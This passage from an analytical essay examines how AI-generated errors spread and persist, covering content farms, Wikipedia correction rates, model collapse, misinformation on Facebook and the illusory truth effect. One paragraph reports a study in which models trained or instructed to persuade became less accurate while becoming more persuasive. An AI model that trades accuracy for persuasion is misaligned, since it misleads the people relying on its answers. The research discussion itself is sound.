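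AI search tools also cite AI-written pages. *Synthetic Sources* classed about 16 percent of the pages these tools cited as AI-generated, from 7.3 percent for ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for Copilot. But *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives 38.9 percent for ChatGPT in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. The choice of questions probably explains some of this gap, since the June figure was 27.5 percent for one type of prompt and 45.8 percent for another. The two studies disagree so much about ChatGPT that neither one's figures are safe to use for AI search in general. Neither study shows how many of the cited pages contain errors.

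### Content farms and bulk propaganda

A content farm is a site, or a group of sites, that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn money from visitors. He and Govindan found a group of 18 food, home and lifestyle sites whose advertising income goes to the same account. The sites have more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. This operation could be counted as one owner, 18 sites or 290,000 posts, so anyone reporting the number of content farms needs to specify what they are counting.

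Another group consists of 32 identical-looking sites that carry no advertising. Their pages link to sites in a Russian network called SAPE, whose customers pay for links that raise their search rankings. The articles seem to be meant mainly for search engines, so visitor numbers would be a poor measure of their effect.

Networks that publish propaganda in bulk so that chatbots will repeat it raise a similar difficulty. Article counts are a poor measure of their influence, because even a million articles don't affect chatbot answers if no chatbot retrieves them or learns from them. On an obscure subject, a single page may be enough, as with the BBC presenter's blog post about hot-dog eating. Prevalence estimates don't help much either, because about 80 percent of the mostly AI-written sites in He and Govindan's web sample have a clear financial motive. A propaganda network could therefore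 be influential and still barely affect the total.

It is better to measure chatbots' answers. In NPR's test, chatbots failed to challenge false stories 7 percent of the time, but that rate alone can't show whether bulk publishing was the cause. An auditor could record which pages each answer cites, check whether a known network published them, and compare the results with those for similar false stories the network did not promote. This would still miss articles that influenced a chatbot through its training data, because the chatbot would have no page to cite.

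### Scientific papers

The highest figure for any of these sources is Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. They counted a paper if a model had helped with any part of it, so a paper with one polished paragraph counts the same as one written entirely by a model.

Longer texts also give authors more chances to use a model. The estimate for abstracts alone was 68 percent. In passages of equal length, it was 68 percent for the discussion, where authors interpret their results, and 32 percent for the methods section. A model's help with the discussion may only smooth the sentences, but a detail it invents in the methods could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the experiment.

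The differences between countries also suggest that much of this is language editing. For all of 2025, the estimate was 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent for papers from other countries. Britain's was 28 percent and South Korea's was 85 percent. If a Korean researcher has a model correct the English in an accurate paper, the paper counts toward the 89 percent even though it contains no new false claims.

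*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a much lower figure for similar literature, based on a detector that classed some of the text as AI-generated in 11.2 percent of medical papers from March 2025. The two estimates are nine months apart and use different collections of papers and different standards for what counts, so they could both be roughly right. Neither involved checking whether the papers' findings were correct.

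Fabricated references are more direct evidence of error. A citation to a nonexistent paper is wrong whether a person or a model wrote it, and software can search for each cited title in a database. Holzwarth and colleagues point to studies by Walters and Wilder (2023), Topaz and colleagues (2026) and Zhao and colleagues (2026) as evidence that invented citations have become more common, which they take as a sign that scientists sometimes fail to check what a model wrote.

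A search can also miss a real source because the author misspelled its title or the database does not cover an old book. As with AI detectors, the auditor can measure this false positive rate on papers from before 2022, and should check a sample of the failed searches from newer papers by hand.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts references or papers. Suppose papers have 40 references each, and one reference in a thousand is invented. If the invented references are scattered at random, about 3.9 percent of papers contain at least one. If they come in batches of ten from a few careless authors, only 0.4 percent of papers do. Scattered references would suggest that occasional carelessness is common, while batches would suggest that a small number of papers need retracting.

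Even a thorough audit of this kind would miss real references that don't support the claims attached to them. In Wiki Education's review, articles with that defect outnumbered those with fake sources by about ten to one. The ratio may be quite different for researchers, who know their literature better than students do. But a fall in fabricated references is not necessarily good news, because as chatbots get better at searching for real papers, they may invent fewer citations while still attributing claims to papers that don't contain them.

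## Do errors pile up, or are they corrected as fast as they arrive?

Counting the false claims in an encyclopedia on a given day measures its stock of errors. The flow is the rate at which new errors arrive and old ones disappear. An encyclopedia can take in thousands of errors a month without getting worse if its editors remove them just as fast.

If *S* is the stock, *i* the number of new errors a month and *c* the rate at which editors correct existing ones, the simplest model is

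*dS/dt = i − cS*

A larger stock also means more corrections, because editors fix a constant share of it. Growth therefore slows down, and the stock levels off at

*S = i / c*

*c* is easier to understand as a half-life, the time editors take to correct half of any batch of errors. Dividing 0.693 by the half-life gives *c*. With 1,000 new errors a month, the stock levels off near 8,700 uncorrected errors if the half-life is six months, and near 34,600 if it is 24 months. Correcting errors twice as fast lowers that level as much as halving the number of new ones.

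Early error counts barely show the difference. If both encyclopedias started with no errors, the first would have about 2,500 after three months and the second about 2,900. After four years, roughly as long as ChatGPT has existed, the second would have reached only three quarters of its final level.

A chatbot's wrong answer adds to the stock of errors only if the reader goes on believing it or publishes it somewhere.

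### How long errors last on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps its old revisions, so researchers can see when an error was added and when it was removed. Some have also planted errors. Alexander Halavais, a professor, added several obscure ones, such as a false claim that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar. Volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

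The philosopher P. D. Magnus ran the same test on biographies of philosophers and got a slower response. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of his false claims within 48 hours. Editors who find one bad edit often check the same user's other edits, and Magnus hid the connection between his, which may explain part of the difference. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports "surprisingly similar results" from a repeat of the test. Magnus's records show that editors removed a story about Norman Malcolm breeding orchids but missed a claim that J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose.

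These results don't fit a constant correction rate. The median response time in the first test was 2 hours 15 minutes, which can only refer to the claims that editors fixed. If editors had removed claims at a constant rate, with half gone in 48 hours, the median for the fixed ones would have been about 20 hours. Editors seem to either catch an error quickly or overlook it for a long time.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, found the same pattern in 21,218 hoaxes, whole articles about things that do not exist. Editors flagged 92 percent of them within a day of the first routine check, but one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year.

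The few long-lived hoaxes add more to the stock than the many that editors catch quickly. Out of 1,000 hoaxes, the 920 that editors flag within a day are online for at most 920 days in total, while the ten that last more than a year are online for at least 3,650. Researchers should therefore estimate the stock by multiplying the inflow by the mean lifetime, not the median. Even the mean will be too low, because the data cover only hoaxes that somebody found. For example, the 2016 study could not have counted *Mustelodon*, an invented prehistoric mammal that survived for 14 years and 9 months until August 2020, according to The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper.

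Errors can also arise in text that nobody has touched, as when a journal retracts a paper that Wikipedia cites. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 762 such citations that needed correcting. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (about 3.7 years), ranging from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 in the life sciences. At the last check, 278 citations were still uncorrected. Leaving these out would have made corrections look much faster, so the team used a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each one as uncorrected at least until that date.

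Their strict definition of a correction required editors to remove the citation or warn readers in the article's text, so a notice in the reference list did not count. A retraction also does not always mean that the finding was false. Only about half of these were for fraud or error, and other papers are retracted for reasons such as plagiarism or authorship disputes. Laura Kurek, a researcher at the University of Michigan, takes a more favourable view in Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. She says that Wikipedia "eventually gets it right" and points out that retracted papers make up less than 0.1 percent of the scientific papers it cites. But if errors have a half-life of 1,344 days, 1,000 new ones a month would still build up to almost 64,000 uncorrected errors.

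None of these studies measured how long AI-written errors last. The most common defect in Wiki Education's review was a claim attached to a real but irrelevant source. Such a claim probably lasts longer than a crude joke, because an editor has to open the source to notice the problem.

### When the press confirms an error

Some errors become harder to remove over time because other publications repeat them. In February 2012 a student called Alex edited Wikipedia to say that a friend, Alan MacMasters, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* reports that the Daily Mirror repeated the claim, and that a year later Alex wrote a full biography of the supposed inventor. When the press picked up its made-up details, Alex cited those reports as evidence. More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2022 a 15-year-old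 reader noticed that the portrait looked edited, and Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion less than a day after the news reached them.

Anyone who had checked Alex's footnotes would have found real articles that supported the text, so an auditor has to check whether any source is older than the Wikipedia claim it supports. The same circular sourcing gave the coati, a relative of the raccoon, the invented name "Brazilian aardvark". The Signpost (2024) recounts how the name became reliably sourced after British newspapers and works from two university presses used it. Widespread use can arguably make an invented nickname real, but it can't change a historical fact such as who invented the toaster.

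Copying is easy to add to the model. Suppose each existing error produces *r* new copies a month. Then

*dS/dt = i + rS − cS*

and the stock levels off at *i / (c − r)*, as long as *c* is larger than *r*. With a half-life of six months, *c* is about 0.116, and 1,000 new errors a month led to a stock of 8,700. If every hundred errors produce five copies a month, the level rises to about 15,300. With ten copies, it rises to about 64,400. With twelve, errors multiply faster than editors can remove them, and the stock never levels off. Near that threshold, a small mistake in estimating *r* makes an enormous difference to the forecast.

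### Feedback through search and training

AI systems can copy an error through retrieval or training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an error soon after it appears on a page, but may stop once somebody corrects the page. Training is slower because a model learns from text that its developer collected earlier, so it can keep repeating an error after somebody fixes the original source. If users publish what the model tells them, the next model may learn the error from their pages.

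Research on model collapse looks at an extreme version of this loop. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on real data, trained a second model on the output of the first, and so on. The models gradually lost information about the real data, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) explains. Rare information is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 1,000 pages written by the model before it. The chance that none of those pages mentions the disease is 37 percent, and if none does, no later model can learn about it. With 10,000 pages, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that simple statistical models lose information slowly when every generation learns from many samples.

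Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the experiment discarded the human data after the first round. When they kept the human data and added each new batch of AI output to it, the models did not collapse. This held for language models and for diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

Later work adds conditions to that reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. But *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper on the simple case of repeatedly estimating a bell curve, *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*. According to *Recursively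 Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small share of AI-generated data does significant damage in some settings, while careful use of it may help in others.

Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the word to any model that does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Under that definition, a stable and useful model can count as collapsed. Other researchers reserve the word for models that get worse every round until they are useless.

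AI models have become much more accurate since 2022, even as AI text has spread across the web. Any harm from training on that text has therefore been smaller than the gains from developers' other improvements. Models could still have lost rare facts while their average accuracy rose. *SynthSentry* (2026) refers to a "fluency-versus-facts divergence", in which language models trained repeatedly on AI output can stay fluent while their facts deteriorate. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to ask each new generation of models the same obscure questions.

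### A model of contagion between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, put people and AI into a single model. Here *e* is the average distortion in people's beliefs, measured by how far those beliefs are from the truth, and *q* is the distortion in what AI tells them. In each round, people learn from one another and from AI, and developers retrain the AI partly on what people now believe:

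*eₜ₊₁ = m × eₜ + b × qₜ*

*qₜ₊₁ = γ × qₜ + (1 − γ) × eₜ*

where

*m = (1 − δ) × (1 − μ) × α*

*b = (1 − δ) × μ × (1 − κ)*

The share of people's information that comes from AI is *μ*. People amplify errors by a factor *α* when they pass them on, and checking or forgetting removes a share *δ* of them each round. A regulator's filter removes a share *κ* of the AI's distortion before it reaches anyone. When the AI is retrained, *γ* is the weight placed on old data.

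The main result is that distortion dies out if *m + b* is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. Since *γ* does not appear in either term, the amount of retraining on social content affects how fast distortion grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens. Setting *m + b* equal to 1 and solving for *κ* gives the weakest filter that prevents growth:

*κ\* = 1 − [1 − α(1 − δ)(1 − μ)] / [(1 − δ)μ]*

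Bos and Bosi's equation does not support their conclusion that a society that would be stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI. A society without AI is stable if *α(1 − δ)* is below 1, and in that case *κ\** is negative for every value of *μ*, so no filter is needed. Filtering is needed only if people already amplify errors faster than they remove them, and then greater use of AI reduces the filtering required. The table shows this for *α* = 1.5 and *δ* = 0.2.

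| Information from AI | *m* | *b* without a filter | Total | Filtering needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.16 | No filter is enough |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 33% |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | None |

This happens because *α* applies only to what people tell one another. In the model, AI passes on its distortion without amplifying it, so replacing gossip with AI answers makes society more stable. The AI also makes no new mistakes, since *q* is just a blend of the AI's past distortion and people's beliefs. Neither assumption is safe for chatbots that sometimes invent facts and give the same answer to millions of people.

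Bos and Bosi also analyse a version in which the AI's distortion stays at a fixed level *q*. If *m* is below 1, society's distortion then settles at

*e = b × q / (1 − m)*

This has the same form as *i / c*, with new distortion from AI in the numerator and the removal rate in the denominator. A stronger filter always helps here because it lowers *b*. The model is therefore a better reason to filter a steady flow of new AI errors than to fear a runaway loop.

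The equations are also approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth. They can show that small errors would start to grow, but not how large the errors would become. Applying the model to a real society would require measuring *α* and *δ*, which is much harder than counting false claims.

### Is correction getting slower?

People who read an AI Overview often don't visit Wikipedia, so they can't notice or fix mistakes there. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan that overviews reduce traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, and a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent.

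If corrections fell in proportion to visits, *c* would drop by 15 percent and the stock of errors would eventually rise by about 18 percent, from 8,700 to 10,200 in the first example. Pages with errors would also get 15 percent fewer visits, so direct exposure to Wikipedia's errors would eventually return to its original level. People who read those errors in an overview would add to the total exposure.

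When visits to Wikipedia fall, corrections probably fall by less. Kumar and colleagues found only a weak tendency for hoaxes with more daily traffic to disappear sooner (a correlation of −0.23), and Shi and colleagues found no significant link between how many people had edited a page and how soon a retracted citation was corrected. But a casual reader exposed the toaster hoax after regular editors had missed it for a decade. A lasting fall in visits could also leave Wikipedia with fewer new volunteers, and the English edition has fewer than 125,000 regular editors for more than 6.5 million articles, according to the BBC.

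Chatbots have no equivalent of these volunteers. In the blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus recalls Jim Hendler saying in a talk that Wikipedia became more acceptable partly because its community changed how it worked. Magnus adds that ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the same way. When someone corrects a chatbot in conversation, the correction usually helps only them, rather than every later reader as an edit to Wikipedia would. But a company can remove many errors at once by releasing a better model.

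### AI tools that find errors

AI can also speed up correction. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) describes CLAIRE, which uses a language model to search English Wikipedia for claims that conflict with other information there and shows editors the evidence. The research behind CLAIRE estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the encyclopedia's facts are inconsistent. Many of these inconsistencies must predate ChatGPT, so a good tool could help editors correct old human errors as well as catch new ones.

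Software can also detect signs of a hoax that readers miss. When Kumar and colleagues asked people to pick out the hoax from a pair of articles, one hoax and one genuine, people were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the team's classifier. People tended to trust well-formatted articles, while the classifier also used the author's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject. It later found hoaxes that no editor had spotted.

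The best evidence that flags speed up repairs comes from RetractionBot, a much simpler program that matches Wikipedia's citations against a database of retractions. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected flagged citations at 2.34 times the rate of unflagged ones. Because a citation has to survive until the bot reaches it, which could distort the comparison, the team counted each one as unflagged until the day it was flagged. The study was observational, so other differences between the citations may explain part of the gap. If flagging caused the whole difference, a bot like this would cut a half-life of 24 months to about ten months, and the stock in the second example from 34,600 to about 14,800.

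RetractionBot uses an official list, but a tool that checks facts without one will raise false alarms. Suppose it checks 1,000 facts, of which 33 are inconsistent. If it catches 30 of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 48 of the 78 flags that editors have to check will be false alarms.

AI can therefore raise both *i* and *c*. If it doubled the monthly number of new errors but its tools tripled the correction rate, the stock would level off a third lower than before. Anyone counting only new errors would still report that the problem had doubled.

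## How much do small errors change what people believe?

A false sentence does not damage a reader's knowledge if the reader disbelieves it or immediately forgets it. To estimate how much errors change beliefs overall, researchers need to know how many people see each piece of content and how much it changes what those people believe. They seldom have both figures for the same content.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

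The best worked example is a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. It estimated how much links on Facebook lowered Americans' willingness to get vaccinated against COVID-19 between January and March 2021. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes the method as a combination of experiments on 18,725 people, crowdsourcing and machine learning. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* explains its four steps in detail.

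1. The researchers showed 8,603 people either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. People stated their willingness to be vaccinated before and after. Seeing one piece lowered it by 1.5 percentage points on average.
2. They repeated the test on 10,122 people with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.
3. Other people rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted they were, and for how harmful they made the vaccine seem. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines did more damage than true ones, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers took the implied harm into account.
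4. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links, and multiplied each prediction by the number of views that Facebook had recorded.

The last step amounts to

*average effect per user = Σₖ (viewsₖ × effect per viewₖ) / number of users*

where *k* stands for a link and the number of users is about 233 million.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 per user. As a rough check, multiplying this by 1.5 points per view gives a drop in vaccination intentions of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published 0.05. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Study*.

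Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that it was viewed 54.9 million times, more than six times the total for all flagged links. The death was real and the article said its cause was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

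CIDRAP reports only that the unflagged sceptical stories had hundreds of millions of views. If they had 500 million, each view would have lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.1 points, only a little less than a view of a flagged falsehood. The difference in the number of views would then explain nearly all of the 46-fold gap in total effect.

### How far to trust the numbers

The researchers tested 130 headlines and predicted the effects of about 13,000 links. If their raters misjudged what makes a headline persuasive, they probably made the same mistake across thousands of links, so the errors would not average out.

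The experiments also measured only the intentions people stated moments after reading. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. A drop of 2.3 points among 233 million people is equivalent to 5.4 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result. The experiments didn't test how often a change in intention led to a missed vaccination.

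Survey participants had to look at the headline, whereas a "view" on Facebook may only mean that someone scrolled past the post. As Iyer (2024) explains in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, the researchers compared flagged and unflagged links after selecting those that lowered intentions, so the 2.28-point total leaves out any increase in intentions from reassuring stories. Multiplying by views also assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline has the same effect as their first, and the average user saw about 12 vaccine links of all kinds in those three months.

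However, the data covered only links, so videos, photos and plain text posts count as zero. VaccineNation therefore calls the result a lower bound.

The ratio of 46 is more reliable than either of the totals used to calculate it. If people ignore half of what scrolls past, or act on half their intentions, both totals shrink by the same proportion and the ratio doesn't change. Diminishing returns from repeated exposure would change it, because they would mostly shrink the unflagged total, since few people saw a flagged link even once.

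### What this means for AI errors

For at least one topic, the Facebook study supports Wachter and colleagues' argument that subtle errors do more harm than blatant ones. Mild, respectable content did far more harm than outright falsehoods because many more people saw it. A checker who looked only for false statements would have approved the Tribune's headline and missed nearly all the harm.

Allen and Rand propose in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* that researchers could decide what counts as misleading by measuring its effect on relevant beliefs. An auditor could use this test when raters disagree about an AI answer that omits some context. If people who read the answer are more often wrong about the subject than people who read a fuller version, the answer is misleading, whatever the raters think of its wording.

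But the sceptical headlines all pushed a single belief in a single direction, which most AI errors don't do. An AI Overview that gets a museum's founding year wrong doesn't reinforce another that misstates a tax threshold. Across thousands of subjects, such errors may add up to a great many slightly wrong beliefs, none of them held firmly or by many people. The closest AI equivalent of the Facebook case would be a repeated slant on one subject, such as regularly understating the side effects of a popular drug.

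To adapt the method, researchers would show some people the AI answer and others whatever they would have read without it, then test both groups on the facts. A neutral control post, as in the vaccine experiments, would give only the gross effect. Raters would then score a larger sample of answers on the features found to predict the effect, and researchers would use those scores to estimate each answer's effect and weight it by views. Facebook released view counts for individual links, and AI companies would have to release something similar for individual answers, or at least for kinds of question.

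### Does repetition make an error more believable?

One wrong answer may have little effect, but people can see the same error several times, in a chatbot, a search summary and the web pages that copied it. People rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, participants read a list of obscure but plausible claims and later rate how true both old and new claims are. The standard explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

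*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, it estimated that repeating a claim raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim would be higher than one of a new claim about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

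The effect varied widely around this average. It was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but 0.17 for headlines, perhaps because people are more wary of news on social media. When participants had to judge whether each claim was true the first time they saw it, the effect was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for advertising claims. Asking whether an answer is right therefore gives readers some protection, though Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection wears off after about two days. Readers of a quick search summary probably don't ask, and the opening date of a hunting season is closer to trivia than to a headline.

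Knowing something about a subject protects people less than one might expect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that even people who accept climate science believed climate-skeptical claims more after repetition. The effect of repetition was at least as large when researchers reworded the claim, although this finding rests on 16 of the 366 results. A chatbot that words the same mistake differently each time would presumably still strengthen belief in it.

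Repetition also makes true statements more believable, and Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect on true and false ones. If about 91 percent of AI Overviews are right, as in Oumi's trivia test, repetition strengthens roughly ten correct beliefs for every wrong one. The effect is also small compared with people's ability to tell true from false. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, the gap in perceived accuracy between true and false statements was about ten times the gap between repeated and new ones. This is less reassuring for subtle errors, because people rate a false statement as less accurate only if they can tell that something is wrong with it.

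### Many repetitions, and the passage of time

Most experiments repeat a claim once or a few times. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated claims up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In their second experiment, 57 people read trivia statements for about an hour and rated them a week later, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

| Earlier viewings | Average truth rating | Change per extra viewing |
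|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.07 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.02 |

The first viewing raised belief as much as all the later ones combined. Beyond nine viewings, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. If each of the 27 viewings had raised belief as much as the first, the total rise would have been almost 17 points on a six-point scale. The actual rise was 1.23 points. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, so in theory belief keeps rising with each viewing, but the gains soon become too small to matter.

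The experiment was small, used only true statements and packed every repetition into one session. Repetition can also reduce trust. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read an interview that repeated one claim up to seven times. The more often the claim appeared, the more readers suspected that somebody was trying to persuade them, and the less they trusted the speaker. Deliberately flooding readers with a claim may arouse the same suspicion, while a careless error that appears in unconnected places gives them no reason for it.

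The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed data from 567 people who sorted trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of some at once and others after a day, a week and a month. On a seven-point scale, statements people had already seen scored 0.67 points higher than new ones in the immediate test, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The effect had therefore shrunk by about two fifths after a day and four fifths after a month.

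The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, however, found no consistent influence of delay. Its estimates were 0.46 standard deviations with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. But those figures mostly compare different studies with different materials. Henderson and colleagues followed the same people through all four tests and committed to their analysis in advance, so their study is the better evidence on this point.

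### Experiments with AI-written text

The evidence so far concerns text that people wrote, or statements in a laboratory. There is less evidence about AI answers, and most of it is about attitudes. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries above the links shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. This is direct evidence that such summaries can change minds, but an attitude to a policy differs from a factual belief, such as when an event happened.

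The largest experiments on chatbots also concern politics. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The same techniques tended to make the models less accurate. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims and evidence, and models apparently become less accurate when they have to produce many such claims.

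The false claims may not have caused the persuasion, because the conversations with more errors also contained more claims of every kind, and readers may have responded to the quantity. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, whereas people asking a model about a hunting season don't ask it to persuade them. The results are therefore a better guide to deliberate campaigns than to careless speech.

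AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average. The reduction had not faded after two months, whereas most of the illusory truth effect disappears within one month. People may retain a reason they have understood for longer than a feeling of familiarity. If so, an AI error that comes with a plausible explanation could last longer than a wrong date given without one, though a study of corrections can't establish that.

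How much an error matters also depends on whether readers check it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. Even if every click was an attempt to check the summary, people checked it right away in fewer than one in ten visits. When there was no summary, they clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits.

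Pew's figures are observational, and people may ask different questions when a summary appears. But Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues report that searches ending without a click rose by a third in that experiment, while users were no more satisfied. Not checking is often sensible, since someone who wants to know an actor's age loses little by trusting a summary that is usually right. Measuring how often people fail to check when it matters would require separate click rates for medical, legal and financial questions.

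### The dispute over scale

Researchers disagree about whether misinformation in general does much harm. In the same 2024 issue of *Nature*, Budak and colleagues reviewed evidence that exposure is low and concentrated among a fringe of people, while Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than people think.

The evidence that people see little misinformation is strong if misinformation means fabricated news. The Pulitzer Center cites a 2020 paper in which such stories made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. Sharing is concentrated among a few people. Among 664,391 registered voters on Twitter, 2,107 accounted for 80 percent of the fake news the group shared around the 2020 election, according to AAAS's *Studied on social media*. Vaccine scepticism had a wider audience. Guess, Nyhan and colleagues estimated from browsing records that 18.5 percent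 of Americans saw a vaccine-sceptical web page in a year, but such pages were only 7.5 percent of the vaccine pages people viewed.

Sceptics also question whether false beliefs change behaviour. *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem* (Adams et al., 2023) argues that nobody has established a causal link. A person who already distrusts doctors may seek out false stories about vaccines and also refuse the vaccine, in which case the stories would be a symptom of the distrust rather than the cause of the refusal. Other researchers reply that a story can be a symptom of distrust and also deepen it.

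Allen and Rand attribute much of the disagreement to definitions, and their Facebook data support this. If researchers count only flagged falsehoods, they find 0.3 percent of views and a drop of 0.05 points, which supports Budak and colleagues. The effect is 46 times as large for the same site and three months if they count all content that leaves people misinformed, which supports Ecker and colleagues. The broader definition is better suited to measuring epistemic harm but harder to apply fairly. Allen and Rand acknowledge that researchers who study misleading but accurate content are much more open to charges of bias.

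Neither side was writing mainly about AI answers, and some of their evidence applies to those answers better than the rest. Fabricated news reaches few people because most people don't look for it. But Google shows AI overviews to people who never asked for them, so there is no reason to expect the errors to reach only a fringe. The evidence that a single exposure has a small effect applies more readily. The effect may be even smaller for many AI errors, because they support no political side and nobody has a motive to believe them.

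Concentrating a false claim's views on fewer people changes its total effect on belief, as well as how fairly that effect is distributed. Suppose a claim gets 1,000 views. By Hassan and Barber's figures, if 1,000 people see it once each, their truth ratings rise by a combined 620 points. If 37 devoted readers see it 27 times each, the combined rise is about 46. Spreading the views widely has 13 times the effect because a person's first few views raise their rating more than later ones do. Many views of fake news go to people it has already convinced, which isn't true of a search engine's errors.

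### When small effects add up

Whether a tiny effect per exposure becomes a large one over billions of exposures depends on what is being added up. Worried researchers often argue that it does, while sceptics answer that it remains tiny.

Small effects can usually be added across people. If one reading in a thousand leaves someone with a false belief, a billion readings by different people produce a million false beliefs, even though each reader's risk was small. The Facebook total comes mainly from this kind of addition.

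Adding across one person's repeated exposures is much less safe, since repetition saturates and fades. Suppose someone meets the same error once a month, each exposure adds the 0.67 points that Henderson and colleagues measured, and 21 percent of whatever has built up survives to the next month. Then the peak after each exposure approaches

*0.67 / (1 − 0.21) = 0.85 points*

After ten years of monthly exposure, the effect would be about a quarter larger than after the first. Simply adding up the effects of each exposure would give 80 points. The model may overstate how quickly people forget, because they often forget more slowly when repetitions are spread out, but no plausible adjustment would bring the effect close to 80 points.

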